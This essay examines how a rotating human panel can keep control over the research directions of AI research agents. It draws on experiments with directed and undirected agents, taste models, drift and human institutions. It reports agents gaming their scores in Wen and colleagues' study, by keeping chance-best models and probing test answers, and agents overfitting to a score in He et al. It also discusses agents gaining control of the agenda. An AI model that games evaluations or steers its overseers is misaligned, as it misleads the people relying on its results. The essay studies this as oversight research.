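Repeating a study can confirm its answer, but someone still has to decide what the agents study next. Under the fourth safeguard, people choose a few research directions, give each one a share of the agents' computing time, and revise the list on fixed dates. The people who make these choices also change. A direction is broader than a question. For example, "Find out why river barriers fail" could be one of the environment agency's directions, and the agents would choose the individual questions within it.

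### Eight directions and a thousand studies

Suppose the agency appoints a panel of six people who keep eight directions going at a time. Every 12 weeks, the panel follows four steps:

1. It reviews each direction with the help of a random sample of its studies.
2. It ends two directions and starts two new ones.
3. It sets each direction's share of computing time for the next 12 weeks, and software enforces the shares.
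4. One member leaves and a new one joins, so each person serves for 72 weeks.

A direction with a fixed end date stops on that date unless the panel renews it, instead of continuing until someone stops it. When it ends, its computing time goes to directions on a reserve list that people have already written.

Let *D* be the number of directions, *h* the hours of human work that each direction takes at a review, *m* the hours that a review takes in any case, and *T* the number of weeks between reviews. The weekly cost is:

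(*m* + *hD*) / *T*

A four-hour meeting of six people takes 24 person-hours. If a new member needs 12 hours to prepare and each direction takes six hours, the panel spends 84 person-hours every 12 weeks, or seven a week.

| Studies a week | Directions | Weeks between reviews | Studies per direction each week | Human hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 12 | 125 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 12 | 250 | 7 |
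| 2,000 | 16 | 12 | 125 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 125 | 21 |

The formula does not include the number of studies, so the agents can double their output without taking more of the panel's time. But each direction the panel chooses then covers more studies, and the agents choose nearly all the questions within it. Even at 1,000 studies a week, the agents complete 1,500 studies in each direction between reviews, and six hours is enough to audit only nine of them at 40 minutes each.

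### Nine agents with and without directions

Two experiments at Anthropic tested whether agents do better research when people give them directions. The first, from April 2026, was the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The weak model supplied imperfect labels, and the agents looked for ways to train a model eight times its size on them. Their score was:

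performance gap recovered = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% would score 0.75.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes two teams of nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents in each team worked in separate workspaces but shared findings and code. In one team, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. The other team got no directions. The directed team improved faster and scored 0.97, while the undirected team scored a little under 0.7, almost three times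 the human researchers' 0.23.

To measure diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as data filtering or self-training, where a model learns from its own outputs. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy across the agents, this time in bits, which use base-2 logarithms. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If five work in one family and two in each of two others, it is 1.4 bits, equivalent to 2.7 equally popular families. If all nine work in the same family, it is zero. The undirected agents soon concentrated in a few families, including self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out.

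Each side had nine agents but only one team, so this is weaker evidence than nine independent agents per side would provide. The agents in a team read one another's findings, so one lucky discovery could raise the whole team's results. The same team could also have done better or worse on a second attempt.

Vague directions may work better than detailed ones. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents that worked from this pool did much worse. Many ideas sounded principled but failed in practice. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. These preliminary runs suggest an organisation shouldn't use the agents' own model to generate a varied list of directions.

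High scores did not guarantee useful methods. The researchers applied the best method to mathematics, where it scored 0.94, and to code, where it scored 0.47. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they measured the production model's preferences too crudely. Wen and colleagues identify this method as one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe it as the agents' best. A single trial of a lesser method is weak evidence about the best one, but it does suggest that a panel should test a direction's results elsewhere before giving that direction more computing time.

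### Starting from a researcher's idea

The second experiment, from August 2026, found no benefit from human directions, as teams with and without them reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues gave each of 30 five-agent teams one of the ideas they had collected from safety researchers, and let 30 other teams choose their own starting point. Both groups worked on the same seven kinds of bad behaviour and read the same kind of literature survey. The agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before they could change it, combine it with other methods, or drop it if something else clearly worked better.

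The human ideas may not have given the agents new directions. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both worked mainly by training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether several human ideas would help a team more than a single idea. They ran 21 teams on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared among their five agents, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The three groups' average scores stayed within one another's margins of error throughout, and the teams without a human idea finished slightly ahead.

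Teams with five ideas began with 1.9 bits of entropy across eight method families, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families. Teams with one shared idea began with 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly six hours for a team that tries 150 methods in 48 hours. In the second half of the runs, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

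Across the main runs on all ten kinds of bad behaviour, diversity did not rise with performance. Chen and colleagues divided each run's entropy by its maximum possible value, so 1 meant an even spread over all families. This figure stayed near 0.5 and fell slightly while scores rose. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when their search was a little more varied. This doesn't show that variety caused the gains, since the first improvements to an untrained model are often the easiest.

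### What the two experiments leave open

The experiments may be compatible because they varied different things. In April, each agent in a team got a different direction, which could keep the nine agents from duplicating one another's work. In August, most guided teams got a single idea, which would not prevent duplication. This can't fully explain the results, because the teams with five different ideas also did no better.

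The August directions were also more specific. A vague instruction to try interpretability tools leaves an agent free to find something that works, whereas the August agents began with a detailed method that a researcher had spent up to eight hours on. They also used a newer model, worked on different problems, and started with a survey of published methods. The April difference could have been luck. The August test on jailbreaks is better evidence about whether different starting points raise scores, because it had seven teams in each group.

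Both experiments measured performance, but the case for human directions is mainly about control. If guided and unguided agents do equally well, people can choose the directions without making the results much worse. A better test of control would measure how much of the agents' work stays in the assigned directions, and how quickly the work moves when people change them. By this measure, the April directions held up fairly well. The August ideas did not, since the agents ended up in almost the same narrow range whatever ideas people had given them. The agents' instructions allowed this, so the result shows that a starting suggestion has little influence, not that agents ignore firm limits.

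A rule that applies to every proposal seems to last longer. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let agents train a model only if an AI judge rated the proposed method as sufficiently surprising. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The agents' scores on the target benchmarks were as good as before or better, but in simulated conversations the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Two runs are too few to show how well such rules work, and an AI did the judging. But a panel could use the same mechanism to enforce its own limits, such as a ban on further studies that rely on satellite embeddings.

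### A model of one researcher's taste

Software can also save human time by predicting what a person would choose. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that studied how a simulated four-legged robot can cross a room full of obstacles. An earlier version of the system had drifted towards small refinements of whichever design scored best. In the new version, agents record a prediction before each experiment. Much like the frozen papers in Chen and colleagues' system, these predictions can't be changed afterwards.

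They also added a model of one researcher's taste, called kkanbu. It holds 54 linked statements about what makes a good experiment, each with a reason. The researcher supplied 12 directly, and the other 42 came from interviews. One statement is that a score nobody can explain isn't a real result. Agents consult kkanbu when they have to decide what to read, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results or which question to pursue next. It finds the relevant statements, and a language model uses them to write an answer in the researcher's voice.

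Zhang and colleagues ran the same eleven lines of research with and without the taste model. The table shows success rates out of 100, weighted towards crowded rooms.

| Result | With the taste model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that disproved their own hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from a trained navigation system | 88.5 | 91.0 |
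| Experiments on adapting the robot after training | 5 | 0 |

Neither group went back to chasing small gains, and the taste model did not clearly improve the scores. One filter that changed the robot's movements after training reached 92.4, but Zhang and colleagues chose its setting using the same test conditions. The taste model mainly changed which approaches the agents explored. Adapting the robot after training was one of four approaches in the researcher's profile, and only the agents with the taste model tried it. Those agents also passed lessons between lines of research. Without the taste model, seven lines separately concluded that the robot's training examples were the problem before one of them acted on that conclusion.

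These differences may have other causes, because a different researcher operated each group. Both groups followed instructions that already contained the researcher's main preferences, so the experiment tested only what the taste model added to those instructions.

A decision by such a model may not count as a human choice. Heidari and Mohseni's criterion would require the researcher to endorse each question personally, but the researcher here had approved the statements in the profile, not the experiments that followed from them. The profile also couldn't cover everything. In nine cases the system flagged its own answer as uncertain, and in five of those it gave advice anyway.

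The taste model is more like a charter that people can query than a person who makes decisions. Its decisions reflect human choice only to the extent that the researcher would have made the same ones. Zhang and colleagues could measure this by asking the researcher to choose between pairs of proposals without seeing the model's answers. The researcher's views could also change during a project, while the profile stays fixed. An organisation that relied on such profiles would need new interviews at each scheduled review to avoid choosing new directions based on outdated views.

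### Drift between reviews

Agents can narrow their work well before the next review, even when they stay within their assigned direction. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents over 500 rounds on four tasks. The agents repeatedly edited the code for training or prompting a language model and kept the edits that raised a score. The edited lines of code stayed as varied as ever, but the number of distinct purposes behind the edits, such as adjusting how fast a model learns, fell by 50% to 70%.

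The agents were also increasingly fitting their work to the score. By round 300, the gains they measured were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. On one task, each round trains a model for five minutes, so 500 rounds take about 42 hours. A panel that meets every 12 weeks would find out long after the narrowing had happened. It may be better to schedule checks by number of experiments than by number of weeks.

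An automatic check could handle much of this. He et al. favoured edits that served neglected purposes, rejected edits too similar to recent ones, and undid changes when the gap between the agents' score and a separate test grew too large. These measures reduced the loss of variety by 69%. The panel would still have to decide which kinds of variety matter, since agents can try many methods on the wrong problem.

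Agents could also drift away from a chosen direction through a series of individually reasonable steps. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) illustrates this, without measuring it, with an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and ends up comparing prompts. The paper proposes keeping the original question in a record beside the current hypotheses and evidence, so that software or a person can compare them.

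There seems to be no published experiment in which people change agents' research directions on a schedule. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Fork-and-Flush*, where they interrupted agents at fixed points but let a score decide what came next. They had noticed that separate runs of the same agent often settled on different approaches and stayed there. On one task, eight runs finished with scores between 68 and 100, and more computing time did not close the gap.

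In Cai and colleagues' method, four agents start with empty workspaces, and the one with the highest score continues. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, the system makes four copies of the leading agent's files. A new agent without the earlier conversation works on each copy, and the highest-scoring one continues. Cai and colleagues tested this on 13 research and engineering tasks with equal budgets, and put the scores on a common scale from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs.

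Clearing the conversation helped even without the copies. On 11 of the tasks, a single run averaged 0.45 without clearing its conversation and 0.55 with clearing. Making copies raised these averages to 0.57 and 0.71. An organisation that changes directions should therefore probably start agents with a clean conversation but let them keep useful files. No human gave these agents a new direction, so the result doesn't show that agents will follow one.

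Researchers could test that directly and cheaply. They could run seven teams with fixed directions, seven whose directions people change halfway through, and seven without directions, then measure how much of each team's work matches its current directions. With five agents per team, 48 hours per run and $4 an hour for each agent, this would cost about $20,000, plus the hardware. Some of the new directions should be topics that agents rarely choose for themselves, because a switch to a topic they often choose is little evidence of who is in control.

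### What happens when people rotate

Most of the evidence on rotation comes from human institutions. DARPA, the US defence research agency, usually hires its programme managers for three to five years and gives them unusual freedom to start and end projects. Its admirers credit the short terms with bringing in new ideas. But no study seems to have separated the effect of the terms from the effects of the managers' freedom and large budgets.

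A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin gives better evidence that turnover can change a research agenda. They examined what happened to fields of life science after 452 eminent researchers died early. The number of papers by the researchers' collaborators fell sharply compared with similar fields. The number by other scientists rose by about 8%, and these papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to enter a field while its leader was alive. A scheduled departure is much less drastic than a death, so its effect could be smaller.

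Company auditing shows how rotation can catch errors. China requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to another partner after five years. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that auditors corrected companies' accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. New partners may notice errors their predecessors missed, and departing partners may check more carefully when they know someone else will soon see their work.

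Italy made listed companies change their entire audit firm after nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found that new firms put in about 17% more hours than usual in their first year, and the quality of reported earnings was lower in their first three years than later. The comparison is loose because the countries and rules differ, but it fits the idea that rotation works better when colleagues who know the work stay on.

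Who chooses the directions may matter more than how often the directions change. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in the James Lind Alliance's priority lists with those in registered British trials. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments in the lists, 37% in non-commercial trials and 86% in commercial ones. This shows that different people would choose a different agenda, but it doesn't show that researchers then followed it. Each of the Alliance's exercises takes 12 to 18 months, so the agency couldn't hold one for every review. It could hold one every two years and draw new directions from the list in between.

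An organisation can also leave part of the choice to chance. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for some exploratory grants since 2013, after reviewers remove unsuitable applications. In a later survey of applicants, 63% supported this and 25% opposed it. The survey shows that many scientists accept lotteries, but it didn't test whether lotteries fund better research. When agents are involved, the main attraction is that a persuasive summary can't improve a direction's chance of winning. Because people would control only which directions enter the draw, a lottery seems best suited to one or two of the eight.

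### Where a rotation can go wrong

Rotating directions can itself give agents control of the agenda if the panel chooses new directions from the agents' reports. Suppose the panel maintains eight directions, replaces the two oldest at each review, and takes both replacements from the agents' suggestions. After four reviews, all eight directions will have come from the agents, although people approved every change.

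The agents' scores can mislead the panel too. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some agents trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance and kept the one with the best score. Others worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted any of the ways the agents cheated. They caught and disqualified these results, but a panel that missed them would have thought the direction with the most cheating was the most promising.

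Panel members should therefore list their own candidate directions before reading the agents' reports. They could also reserve one of the two new places for a suggestion from people with first-hand knowledge, such as flooded households or the engineers who maintain the barriers. Agents could still suggest the other, as long as the record shows where each direction came from.

Short periods would make the agency drop hard problems too early. The best trained system in Zhang and colleagues' study came from the third experiment in its line of research. The first two had disproved their hypotheses, and the explanation for those failures led to the third. A panel that ended a direction after two failures would have missed that system. Short periods also lose a larger share of their time to setup. If a new direction takes two weeks to set up, this uses 17% of a 12-week period but half of a four-week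 one.

Agents can't speed up all research. For example, a study of how a barrier behaves in winter floods has to wait for winter. If every direction had to show results within 12 weeks, the agency would favour questions it could measure quickly, as the heart drug researchers did. The panel could give two of its eight directions a term of two years and state in advance what it expects to see by then. It should cap the number of long terms, or agents or managers could protect a favourite topic by calling it a hard problem.

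Frequent turnover can also weaken the people it is meant to keep in charge. A 2006 survey of legislators in all 50 US states by John Carey and colleagues found that term limits shifted influence from legislatures to governors. Similarly, a new panel member would know less than the agents about what earlier studies had found, which would shift real authority to the agents.

Replacing one member at a time leaves five who remember why the panel ended a direction. A written record of those reasons helps later members, who may otherwise bring back a failed direction because an agent describes it well. The departing member could also stay for one more period as an adviser without a vote. If advising takes 12 hours over that period, the panel's work rises from seven hours a week to eight.
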